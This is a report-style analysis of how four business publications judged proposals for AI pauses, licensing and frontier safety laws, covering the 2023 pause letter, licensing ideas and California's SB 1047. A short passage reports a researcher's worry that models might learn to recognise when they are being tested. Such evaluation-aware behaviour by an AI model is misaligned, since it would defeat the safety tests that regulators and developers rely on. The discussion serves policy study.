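# How the Business Press Has Judged AI Pauses, Licensing and Frontier Safety Laws, 2023–2026

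## Who speaks for each publication, and what was being proposed

Since early 2023, governments, researchers and AI companies have argued over whether to slow the development of frontier models, license it, or pass laws meant to make it safer. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and laws usually define them by the computing power or money spent on training. The proposals stem from a worry about catastrophic risk, the possibility that people misuse AI or lose control of it and it causes mass deaths, very large damage or, at worst, human extinction.

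Four business publications have taken positions in the debate over AI pauses, licensing and frontier safety laws. The Wall Street Journal is a New York daily with about 4.8 million subscriptions in the quarter to June 2026, according to its parent company, News Corp (2026). The Financial Times is a London daily, and The Economist is a London weekly founded in 1843. Bloomberg Opinion is the commentary arm of Bloomberg, the financial data and news company. Each prints many opinions about AI, most of which represent only the views of the person who signed them.

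### Editorials, columns and guest op-eds

An editorial is an unsigned article that gives the publication's view. A column is a signed article by a regular writer and does not necessarily represent that view. A guest op-ed is a signed article by an outsider, which the publication prints without endorsing.

Editorials are unsigned because they speak for a newspaper's editorial board. The Star Tribune, a Minnesota newspaper, tells readers that the writer of an editorial represents the board and "may or may not agree in full" with it. The board usually reaches a consensus before assigning a member to write. News reporters take no part, and they learn of the board's election endorsements when readers do. Practice differs from paper to paper, but an editorial is generally a collective judgment that can't be inferred from the paper's news coverage.

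That last point matters most at the Wall Street Journal. Its editorial board follows a creed printed on the opinion page, "We speak for free markets and free people", which also invokes Thomas Jefferson and Adam Smith. The creed does not always match conservative politics. In July 1984 the board proposed a constitutional amendment to open the country's borders. The board's views can also conflict with the newsroom's work. In July 2020 more than 280 journalists and other staff complained to the publisher that opinion articles often contradicted the paper's reporting. Why Evolution Is True's *Wall Street Journal proudly proclaims that it’s not The New York Times* (2020) quotes the board's reply, which promised to keep promoting free people and free markets "as long as our proprietors allow us the privilege". A Journal news story about dangerous AI is therefore no evidence of what the board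 wants done about it.

The Financial Times signs its editorials "The Editorial Board" and publishes them almost daily. Five appeared between 22 and 27 November 2025, including two on the British budget and one on whether to ban ransom payments to hackers.

Almost every article in The Economist is unsigned, so a missing byline does not mark a piece as the paper's official view. That view appears in its editorials, which it calls leaders. In a 2021 account of its practices, The Economist explained that staff debate the leaders each week in meetings open to every editorial employee, and that articles are often the work of a "hive mind". Its news and analysis also carry the paper's perspective, so an unsigned business article may well lean one way on AI regulation, but the leaders are the place to look for recommendations. In the same account, the paper describes its starting point as a presumption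 against government, under which the state should take power or wealth from individuals only with an excellent reason. This leaves room for regulation that has such a reason.

Bloomberg's editorials are the newest of the four. When the company launched its opinion section, then called Bloomberg View, it defended unsigned editorials on the grounds that they could be "logically consistent" from one article to the next. Poynter's *Why Bloomberg View is publishing old-fashioned editorials* reports that the section also pledged itself to nonpartisanship, free markets and "data-driven solutions". The editorials are easy to recognise by their label, such as the line that opens a May 2023 editorial on bank deposits, listed by the media service Qwoted: "The Editors are members of the Bloomberg Opinion editorial board."

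Bloomberg, by contrast, labels its columns as personal views. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, by the technology columnist Parmy Olson (2026), carries a notice that it "does not necessarily reflect the opinion of the editorial board" or of Bloomberg LP and its owners. The board may agree with her, disagree, or never have discussed the matter, so a reader who wants to know Bloomberg's position on a slowdown has to find an editorial.

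### The four proposals

| Proposal | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development pause | Halts or deliberately slows the building of more capable models | The open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months |
| Licensing | Requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a model | The federal licensing agency that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to the US Senate in May 2023 |
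| Safety law | Makes frontier developers publish safety plans, report incidents or take care to prevent catastrophe, without requiring permission to release | California's bill SB 1047, of 2024 |
| State-law moratorium | Stops US states from making or enforcing AI laws | The ten-year ban that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 |

Licensing and safety laws are easy to confuse because both put duties on the same few companies. A licensing rule keeps a model off the market until an official approves it, while a safety law lets the developer release it without approval but makes the developer answer to a regulator or court if it breaks its duties. An editorial board can therefore consistently reject licensing and accept a safety law. Governments can also control releases without a licensing statute, for instance through export controls. This is known as de facto licensing.

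The state-law moratorium is a form of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress could also preempt state laws by passing a national safety law that replaces them, which would leave developers with one set of duties instead of fifty. A moratorium without a federal law would leave them with none. So an editorial that calls for "one national standard" may be calling for federal regulation or for no regulation, depending on the details.

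The word "moratorium" has two opposite meanings in the AI debate. In science it usually means that researchers stop work, as leading biologists did in 1974 with certain gene-splicing experiments, and people who wanted a pause in AI development used it in this sense. In Congress in 2025 it meant that state legislatures should stop regulating AI while developers carried on. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe will probably favour the first and oppose the second, and a headline that a newspaper "backs an AI moratorium" could refer to either. The terms "development pause" and "state-law moratorium" distinguish the two.

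### Three questions to ask of an editorial

Editorials on AI vary in subject and tone, but they can be compared on three questions: whether the editorial supports the proposal, opposes it, or proposes amending it; which argument decides its position; and whether it dismisses catastrophic risk, acknowledges it, or changes its recommendation because of it.

The third question is the one most open to misreading. Editorial writers routinely concede a point before arguing against it, and a solemn paragraph about extinction costs a board nothing if the recommendation would have been the same without it. Only a risk that changes the recommendation has been given real weight. Consider an invented editorial:

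> Some of the scientists who built artificial intelligence fear that it could help terrorists make a plague, and lawmakers are right to listen. But the state's AI safety bill would make every developer file a 200-page plan. Google can afford the lawyers for that, but a small start-up can't. China will keep developing AI while companies here do the paperwork. The governor should veto the bill.

The editorial opposes the bill and calls for a veto, mainly because the bill's costs to small firms would give large ones an advantage. (The stronger version of this argument, that big companies shape rules to keep rivals out, describes a form of regulatory capture.) Without the sentences on lawyers and start-ups, the editorial would barely explain what is wrong with this bill in particular. Removing the sentence on China would weaken the case for a veto but leave it intact. The editorial acknowledges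 the risk in its opening sentence about the plague but gives it no weight, since the case for a veto would be the same without that sentence.

Suppose the last line had been "The governor should sign the bill once it exempts small firms, because no insurer can cover a plague." The first answer would become "amend". The risk would now be part of the argument, since the editorial would give no other reason to sign the bill.

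How much weight an editorial gives catastrophic risk is separate, however, from whether it supports a proposal. A board might oppose a pause because it believes a pause would leave the most dangerous systems to a less careful government, in which case catastrophic risk has still changed its recommendation. Another board might have examined the danger and found it remote. Its editorial would then rank as dismissing or merely acknowledging the risk, even if its judgment was sound. The questions sort editorials by what they argue and cannot establish what their writers privately believe or whether they are right.

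### Owners and their dealings with AI companies

All four publications belong to companies with business interests of their own, and some of those companies take money from AI developers.

The Wall Street Journal belongs to Dow Jones, a division of News Corp. On 22 May 2024 News Corp agreed to let OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, display its journalism and use it to improve OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) gives no price, but the Journal put the value at more than $250 million over five years, according to a list of such deals in Press Gazette, a British trade publication. News Corp reached a three-year agreement with Meta, the owner of Facebook, in March 2026. Both companies confirmed the agreement but withheld the figures, according to TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*. The Journal reported that it was worth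 up to $50 million a year.

In October 2024 the News Corp subsidiaries that publish the Journal and the New York Post sued Perplexity, an AI search company, for copyright and trademark infringement. In August 2025 Perplexity lost its bid to have the case dismissed or moved to California, according to *Authors versus algorithms*, by the law firm Bird & Bird. News Corp calls its policy "woo and sue", and in August 2026 it reported advanced talks with several more companies.

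Spread evenly, the two deals would bring News Corp about $100 million a year, a little over 1% of its $9.03 billion revenue in the year to June 2026. The money probably matters more to profit than to revenue, because selling existing articles costs little. The company named content licensing among the reasons for Dow Jones's growth.

Nikkei, the Japanese newspaper group, has owned the Financial Times since 2015. The FT reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 April 2024, a few weeks before News Corp. OpenAI's *We’re bringing the Financial Times’ world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024) describes an agreement under which ChatGPT may show attributed summaries and quotations from FT articles, and the two companies will develop AI products for FT readers together. The announcement does not disclose a sum, but it mentions that the FT had also bought ChatGPT access for all its employees. Press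 Gazette lists further FT arrangements with the start-up ProRata (August 2024) and Microsoft (October 2024). It also lists a Google pilot programme for AI features in Google News, which the FT joined in February 2026 and which is not a licensing deal.

Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family, owns 43.4% of The Economist's shares, most of which it bought in 2015 from Pearson, a British education publisher, according to The Economist's own account. The Canadian investor Stephen Smith bought a further 26.9% from the Rothschild family in a purchase completed on 23 April 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm that advised him. Together they hold about 70% of the company, but their control is limited because no shareholder may cast more than 20% of the votes and independent trustees must approve the choice of editor. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind,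 joined the company's board as a non-executive director in 2019 and was still on it in 2021.

In October 2026 The Economist joined SPUR, a coalition of publishers that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). Bloomberg Opinion belongs to Bloomberg LP, the private company that Michael Bloomberg founded and still controls. Press Gazette's list, which runs to late May 2026, includes no AI deal for either The Economist or Bloomberg, but it may be incomplete, since Press Gazette asks readers to report omissions.

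Anthropic first paid a news publisher late in the period, under an agreement with the Associated Press, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (November 2026).

None of these ties proves bias. It is hard to say whether any bias would be for or against regulation, since News Corp earns money from some AI companies while suing another, and the companies disagree about regulation. The Journal's board also held its free-market views for generations before anyone offered to license the paper's archive. Better evidence of bias would be a board that changed its position soon after its owner signed a contract, with no new event or argument to explain it.

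### What the evidence can support

Few people have systematically measured what these opinion pages print. Tanskanen's *Values and politics of Wall Street Journal editorials* places the Journal's editorials on two scales, one from liberal to conservative and the other from socially liberal to traditional values. It finds them strongly right-wing and mostly socially conservative. The analysis appeared on a personal website and covers editorials in general, not those about AI. It gives some reason to expect the editorial board to dislike new regulation, as does the Journal's creed, but it cannot show how the board treats a risk of catastrophe.

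The answers therefore have to come mostly from close reading, which paywalls make harder. All four publications charge for access, and many of their editorials circulate as an opening paragraph or a few lines quoted by a supporter or an opponent. This is a bigger problem for the third question than for the first, because editorials often acknowledge catastrophic risk near the top and give their recommendation at the end. Someone who reads only the opening may think the board is more concerned than its conclusion suggests, while someone who sees only an opponent's quotation may miss the acknowledgment altogether.

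Syndication causes a different kind of confusion, because newspapers buy articles from one another and often write new headlines for them. The headline on Newsday's copy of Olson's column, for example, may not be the one Bloomberg's readers saw. The byline can mislead too. The Irish Times' *Canadian billionaire Stephen Smith buys 27% stake in The Economist* (2026) is a Financial Times story, as the copyright line at the bottom shows. An editorial republished this way may lose its editorial label, and a column may lose its disclaimer.

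Failing to find an editorial does not prove that a publication's board was silent. Proving that would require a complete index of what the board published. At five editorials a week, the FT's board alone would have published about a thousand between March 2023 and December 2026, and one about a Californian bill could easily have a headline that mentions neither California nor AI.

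## 2023: the call for a six-month pause and the first licensing proposals

No laboratory paused in response to the 2023 proposals, and Congress created no licensing agency. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) noted that President Trump repealed the AI order President Biden signed in October 2023. Most of the 2023 argument over pausing and licensing took place between late March and the end of May, when ChatGPT was at most six months old.

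### What the letter, Altman and the extinction statement asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, made the first proposal. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable and include "all key actors". Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Existing models could stay on the market, and most AI research could continue.

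The threshold was loose because OpenAI had not disclosed how big GPT-4 was, so outsiders could not easily tell what would count as more powerful. On 31 March the Future of Life Institute suggested a way round this in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that most researchers treat the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover every run above a certain amount, which it did not specify.

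By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Signatories included Elon Musk, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The early list contained false names because the letter leaked onto social media before the institute had set up proper checks.

On 16 May Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take a licence away (quoted in Wheeler, 2023). In his written testimony he was more cautious, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, liked the idea of a licence, as did Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who had signed the pause letter and who testified alongside Altman. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, Marcus wanted a safety review, like the one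 America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines, before companies could release a system like ChatGPT widely. A few days later Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, echoed Altman's call, as Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* reported.

At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and many leading researchers signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had recently left Google, told The Spectator, in *Can regulation stop artificial intelligence wiping out humanity?* (2023), "We may be history". The statement contained no policy proposals, so an editorial board could have agreed with it and still opposed both the pause and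 the licensing agency.

### How a licence would work

Altman's proposal to the Senate had almost no detail. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) published *Frontier AI Regulation*, the fullest attempt to supply some. The group included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Two of the academics, Shahar Avin and Gillian Hadfield, had signed the pause letter.

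Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. A model can acquire dangerous abilities that its developer neither intended nor noticed. Once the public has access to it, the developer may be unable to prevent misuse. Copies also spread through theft, open release or imitation, and nobody can recall them. Because a regulator who waits for harm may be too late, their paper called for oversight to begin while a model was still in development.

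They proposed that government, industry, academics and civil society first agree on standards for what a careful developer has to do. Their opening list had four duties: assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the results, and keep monitoring it afterwards for new dangers.

Developers would also register with a regulator the large models they were training and report what their tests had found. Without this, the regulator would know only what companies chose to publish, and could not update the standards or notice if anyone ignored them.

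The last part is enforcement. The paper's mildest option is voluntary certification. A stronger one is a supervisory body that can punish developers for breaking the standards. The strongest is requiring a licence to release a model, and perhaps to train one.

Under a licensing law, a company planning a training run large enough to be covered would register the run, train the model and test whether it could help an amateur make a pathogen. Outside experts would run the same tests. The regulator would review both sets of results and grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it on conditions, such as keeping the model's parameters secret. If users later found a way round the safeguards, the company would have to report it, and the regulator could withdraw the licence. Without the requirement for the regulator's approval, the scheme would be a safety law rather than a licensing law.

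Opponents of licensing argued mainly that it would benefit big companies. Fortune (2023) found Altman's support for rules unsurprising, since technology companies expected regulation and were trying to shape it to their advantage. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail, and would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build them. Anderljung and colleagues themselves saw a risk of regulatory capture. These arguments rested on motives and incentives, because in 2023 there was no licensing regime for frontier models to test them against.

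The charge reached the business press at the end of May, when The Economist's business section ran *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023). The accusation in the subheading was that the giants wanted "to hold back open-source competitors". The article gives the view of its writer, who speaks as "your columnist", whereas The Economist had set out its official view in a leader a month earlier.

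### The Economist: new rules but no pause

The Economist opposed the pause in a leader published on 22 April 2023, "How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence". It said that heavy regulation or a pause "today seems an over-reaction" and that a pause "would also be unenforceable". The leader and a long science article from the same issue are preserved together as The Economist's *How GPT models could go wrong* (2023).

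The leader gave several reasons for the charge of over-reaction but none for the claim about enforcement. It argued that stories of catastrophe involve "a huge amount of guesswork", and that many assume a future AI would have unlimited energy, money and computing power, which people could deny it. It cited a 2022 survey in which 48% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. A quarter put the chance at zero, and the median answer was 5%. The leader discounted even these figures because, it said, experts tend to overstate the risks in their own field.

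The science article shows where that last point came from. Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with strong records in prediction. The median expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. One possible explanation for the gap is that people choose to work on AI because they already believe it is momentous.

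That is a reason to distrust the experts, but it hardly proves that the forecasters were right. Even the smaller number, a 0.38% chance of losing nearly everyone, comes to about 30 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Whether a six-month delay is an over-reaction to that risk depends on how far it would lower the chance, which The Economist did not discuss.

The leader was more thorough on the alternatives to a pause. It set out a range of approaches:

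- Britain proposed a "light-touch" approach, with no new rules or regulators, and America had so far done much the same.
- The European Union was drafting a law that sorted uses of AI by risk, demanded more monitoring and disclosure as the risk rose, and banned some uses outright.
- Some people wanted governments to treat AI like medicines, with a dedicated regulator, strict testing and approval before release.
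- China already required companies to register AI products and undergo a security review, though The Economist suspected that political control was the larger motive.

The paper thought the British approach too weak for a technology that might matter as much as cars, planes and medicines. It judged the EU's model "closest to the mark", but found its categories overwrought and preferred general principles. It said companies should have to disclose how they train, run and monitor their systems, and submit to inspections. It thought a dedicated regulator might follow later. It also saw a possible case for treaties like those on nuclear weapons, "should plausible evidence emerge of existential risk".

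The Economist opposed the pause and put off anything like licensing, but supported what would now count as a safety law. It favoured a proportionate response, acting on the harms people can see and building institutions that can tighten the rules later. The paper wanted regulation "for more mundane reasons than saving humanity", so its case for disclosure and inspections did not depend on the risk of extinction. Only its secondary proposals did, namely the treaties and a research body to monitor existential risk, modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.

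Only the science article covers the difficulty of testing models before approving them. Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, expected such testing to get harder as systems improved. Holden Karnofsky, an adviser to a non-profit that had tested GPT-4, thought models might learn to recognise when someone was testing them. If they were right, a licence would guarantee less as models became more capable, which is a better objection to licensing than any in the leader.

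### The Financial Times: approval for critical uses

The Financial Times seems to have given its view in *AI needs superintelligent regulation* in the second week of May, shortly before Altman's testimony. The copy reposted by Today in the Markets, a site that republishes FT pieces, has no byline and is built around recommendations to governments. It reads like an FT editorial, so the editorial board probably wrote it.

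The article treats a pause as premature, arguing that "pauses are pointless unless clearer governance regimes can be put in place". It leaves open whether the board would have accepted one afterwards. It recommends three steps first: the industry should agree on principles of transparency, accountability and fairness; existing regulators should adapt their rules to AI; and governments and universities should build their own expertise, so that they depend less on the companies they oversee.

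It then suggests two systems for governments to consider. Algorithms in "a few critical, life-and-death areas", such as healthcare, the courts and the military, would need approval before use, much as medicines need FDA approval. Consumer products would fall under "governance by accident", as in the airline industry, where international authorities can order changes to every aircraft once someone finds a fault.

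The FT would require approval before AI was put to certain uses, such as helping judges set bail, however small the model. Altman's licence would instead apply to very powerful general-purpose models, whatever customers did with them. Under the FT's scheme, a company could have sold a new frontier chatbot without permission, and regulators would have stepped in once it did harm.

The FT based its position on the worry that discrimination, disinformation and fraud would provoke a backlash and deprive society of the benefits of AI, not on catastrophic risk. The article cites Hinton's departure from Google as a warning about those everyday abuses but does not mention his fear for human survival. The omission matters for the airline comparison. Investigators can learn from a plane crash because the rest of the world survives it, but an accident on the scale Hinton had in mind might leave nobody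 to learn from it.

A harsher FT piece had appeared in April, which The Irish Times (2023) republished under the FT's copyright line. It called for expert independent institutions with the power to audit AI companies' algorithms and "restrict their use". It said governments had so far done little more than wave a small red flag at an accelerating train. It is unclear whether the piece was an editorial or a column, so it is weak evidence of the editorial board's position.

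We have found no 2023 editorial by the Journal's or Bloomberg's editorial board on the pause, licensing or Biden's order, so their positions that year are unknown. The Journal is unlikely to have supported a licensing agency, given its free-market views. Its position on a pause is harder to infer, because the letter first called for companies to pause voluntarily.

### Noonan and Hogarth go further

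The Journal did print a case for stopping AI. In the week of the letter's release, Peggy Noonan answered the title of her column, *A Six-Month AI Pause?*, with "No, Longer Is Needed". She wanted a pause of "a few years" and a world congress to discuss what to do.

Noonan's main argument for a halt was that the companies that built the internet were now setting the moral limits of AI, and their record gave no grounds for trust. She cited Facebook as her chief example, because it had known from its own research that Instagram was toxic for some teenage girls and had changed almost nothing. Her opinion column relied here on the Journal's own news reporters, who had uncovered the story. She also quoted Hinton, who had told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity.

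The danger did change Noonan's recommendation. Distrust of Facebook alone would support fines or a break-up, but only a threat to civilisation would justify halting a whole technology for years. But she did not say who would enforce the halt, or what would happen if another country ignored it.

Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, dealt with both questions in an April 2023 guest essay for the FT, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (reposted by Today in the Markets). He defined "God-like AI" as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own and can transform the world around it. He had signed the pause letter and called it "a valuable first step".

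Hogarth argued that AI capabilities had outpaced safety work. The computation used for the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, while fewer than 100 people across the leading laboratories worked on alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that match human values. By his 2021 count, alignment researchers made up about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's. He also argued that researchers could not predict what the systems they were developing would do.

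Hogarth wanted governments to regulate narrow AI tools like new drugs, which go through trials, and God-like AI like "gain-of-function" research, which alters viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Governments control that research more tightly than drugs and have at times suspended it. As a thought experiment, he described "The Island", a sealed and highly secure facility where experts could try to build God-like AI. Attempts anywhere else would be illegal, and nothing could leave for commercial use until the experts had proved it safe. He suggested turning the leading companies into an organisation like CERN.

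The Economist had also cited CERN as a model, but for a body that would monitor the companies from outside, whereas Hogarth's would replace them. He still owned a small stake in Anthropic, so he could lose money if his proposal were adopted, and he promised to stop investing in companies that contributed to the race. In June 2023 the British government appointed him to lead its new AI taskforce.

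His essay influenced at least one of the FT's own writers. A signed column that spring, which Today in the Markets also reposted, cited his idea of a CERN-like agency and called for debate on "more radical approaches" to the long-term dangers. The presumed May editorial mentions neither the agency nor the need for such a debate. FT readers in those weeks could have mistaken its contributors' alarm about extinction for the paper's own view.

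### The first objections, and the institute's replies

The first reaction to the letter was largely hostile. Within a day or so, Meyer (2023) collected the complaints in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* and noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had barely responded. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, called the proposal "ill-advised" in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*. Most of the serious criticism concerned enforcement, foreign rivals and how the pause would be used.

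The Future of Life Institute argued that a pause could be enforced because only "a very small pool of actors" could train models of that size, and inspectors could measure the computation they used. This is plausible as a design, but in 2023 governments had no system for tracking large pools of computing power, and the letter listed such tracking as something policymakers still had to build. An immediate pause would have depended on companies keeping their word. Hogarth's plan was stronger on enforcement because he wanted governments to control access to the advanced chips that laboratories need to train frontier models.

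UnHerd (2023) objected at once, on 29 March, that stopping in the West would not stop anyone else. The institute answered that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system that nobody can control. The first answer holds only for a pause that ends on time, but the letter had asked for "at least" six months. It also does not support the pause of years that Noonan wanted. The second answer persuades only people who already think the next models might be uncontrollable. Hogarth added that the Chinese Communist Party was unlikely to let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping, and that American export controls on chips would hold China back in any case. Both claims were forecasts, and the later record of Chinese models is a better guide to them than anything available at the time.

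The FT's complaint that a pause is pointless without governance was partly unfair, because the letter called for a long list of measures, including new regulators, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. But the critics had a point about timing. The institute conceded that all this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that a pause would "help channel the political will" to get it done. The two sides wanted many of the same rules, but the FT wanted governance first, while the institute thought governments would not hurry unless something dramatic happened.

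The institute's favourite precedent was the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on rules for the gene-splicing experiments they had suspended. It shows that researchers can pause their work and resume it without wrecking their field. Unlike the AI companies, however, those biologists were not racing one another to sell a product.

In April 2026 an opinion article in Jewish World Review looked back on the letter, which had drawn about 31,000 signatures. The article said that there had been no pause, that AI had sped up, and that "nothing fundamentally broke". That is evidence against predictions of disaster within three years, but the letter made no such prediction. Its signatories had asked for time to prepare for systems that did not yet exist, and three years without a catastrophe cannot show that the preparation was unnecessary.

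### Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an order that was much milder than a licensing requirement. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported it that morning. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write standards for that testing. The order thus included the standards and reporting from the scheme that Anderljung and colleagues had published in July, but not the licence.

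The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about a hundred times the figure that Hogarth had given for the largest model of 2022. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* describes critics who called this an arbitrary limit on development and argued that similar limits on earlier technologies would have left the world poorer. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but this one only required developers to report and did not stop anyone from training a larger model, so the comparison with a ban was exaggerated.

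None of the four boards is on record with an editorial about the order. The closest piece in The Economist is *The world wants to regulate AI, but does not quite know how*, an article published just before Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It was not an editorial, and it described disagreement over "what is to be policed, how and by whom".

The Financial Times ran a signed column by John Thornhill, the founder of Sifted, an FT-backed news site about European start-ups. Thornhill rated the order well above the summit's "worthy but toothless" declaration because it placed real demands on companies. He saw the order as aimed mostly at present harms such as discrimination and disinformation. The declaration was blunter about danger. In it, 28 governments, including those of America and China, accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic,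 harm", as Lawfare quotes it. Thornhill also expected the administration to struggle to turn the order into legislation, given the divisions in Washington. Congress never passed such legislation, which left the next president free to repeal the order.

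## 2024: California's SB 1047

California made the first serious attempt to pass a safety law for frontier models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Columbia Journalism Review reported that he had the idea after attending "salons" where researchers, entrepreneurs and philosophers discussed the future of AI. He wrote the bill with advice from the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction. By August 2024, 31 states had passed AI laws on matters such as deepfakes and facial recognition, but only Wiener's bill dealt with the technology and its risks more broadly.

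The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The Economist opposed the bill before the final votes. After the veto, the Financial Times asked for better rules, preferably federal ones.

### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The computing threshold matched the one in Biden's executive order. A company that adapted someone else's covered model came under the bill only if the extra training, called fine-tuning, took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

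The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- losses on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them;
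- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was complying. The developer had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything that could endanger the public. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat its tests, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

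SB 1047 was a safety bill rather than a licensing bill because no official had to approve a model's release. The developer decided whether the model was safe enough and might have to defend that decision in court. The standard was reasonable care, roughly what a sensible developer would have done in the same position. A court would consider how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that negligence law already required AI developers to take reasonable care. On that view, the bill mostly clarified what reasonable care meant for frontier models.

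Several provisions would let outsiders check on developers. From 2026, an independent auditor would examine each developer every year. A senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the state's attorney general. The bill would also protect employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk, from retaliation for reporting violations or dangerous models to the state. This protection would apply even when the employer had broken no law, and it would cover models below the thresholds.

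The attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules. If a violation killed or injured someone, led to property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $200 million, the limits would be $20 million and $60 million. The court could also award damages or issue an injunction.

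Other parts of the bill drew less attention. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's new thresholds and audit rules. The state would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

### How the bill changed on its way to the governor

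Wiener's original bill was stricter. Its threshold was based on computing power alone, so it would have covered smaller companies as computing became cheaper. It required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, and to submit their protocols under penalty of perjury. A new Frontier Model Division would have overseen developers. The 16 May version also kept the original developer liable for a model however much another company had altered it.

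Wiener removed or softened all of this over the summer. The final amendments replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, perjury with civil penalties for lying to the state, and the new division with the smaller board. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, told Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the amendments "window dressing".

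The amendment that weakened the bill most restricted lawsuits. The final text roughly limits fines to cases where a critical harm has happened or is imminent, but it places no such condition on injunctions, so the attorney general could still have asked a court to stop a reckless release. Anthropic's letter listed the bill's treatment of injunctions among the company's remaining concerns. Brookings overstated the change when it wrote that the attorney general could not sue until a critical harm had happened or was imminent, and Columbia Journalism Review overstated it in a similar way.

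Opposition grew as the bill became milder. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records that the state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. The Senate approved the final version on 29 August by 29 to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Kris Yotam's wiki entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives that vote as 30 to 9 and the Assembly's vote the day before as 48 to 16.

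By then both sides were lobbying so heavily that Newsom said the bill had "created its own weather system", Communications of the ACM reported. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed".

### Newsom's veto

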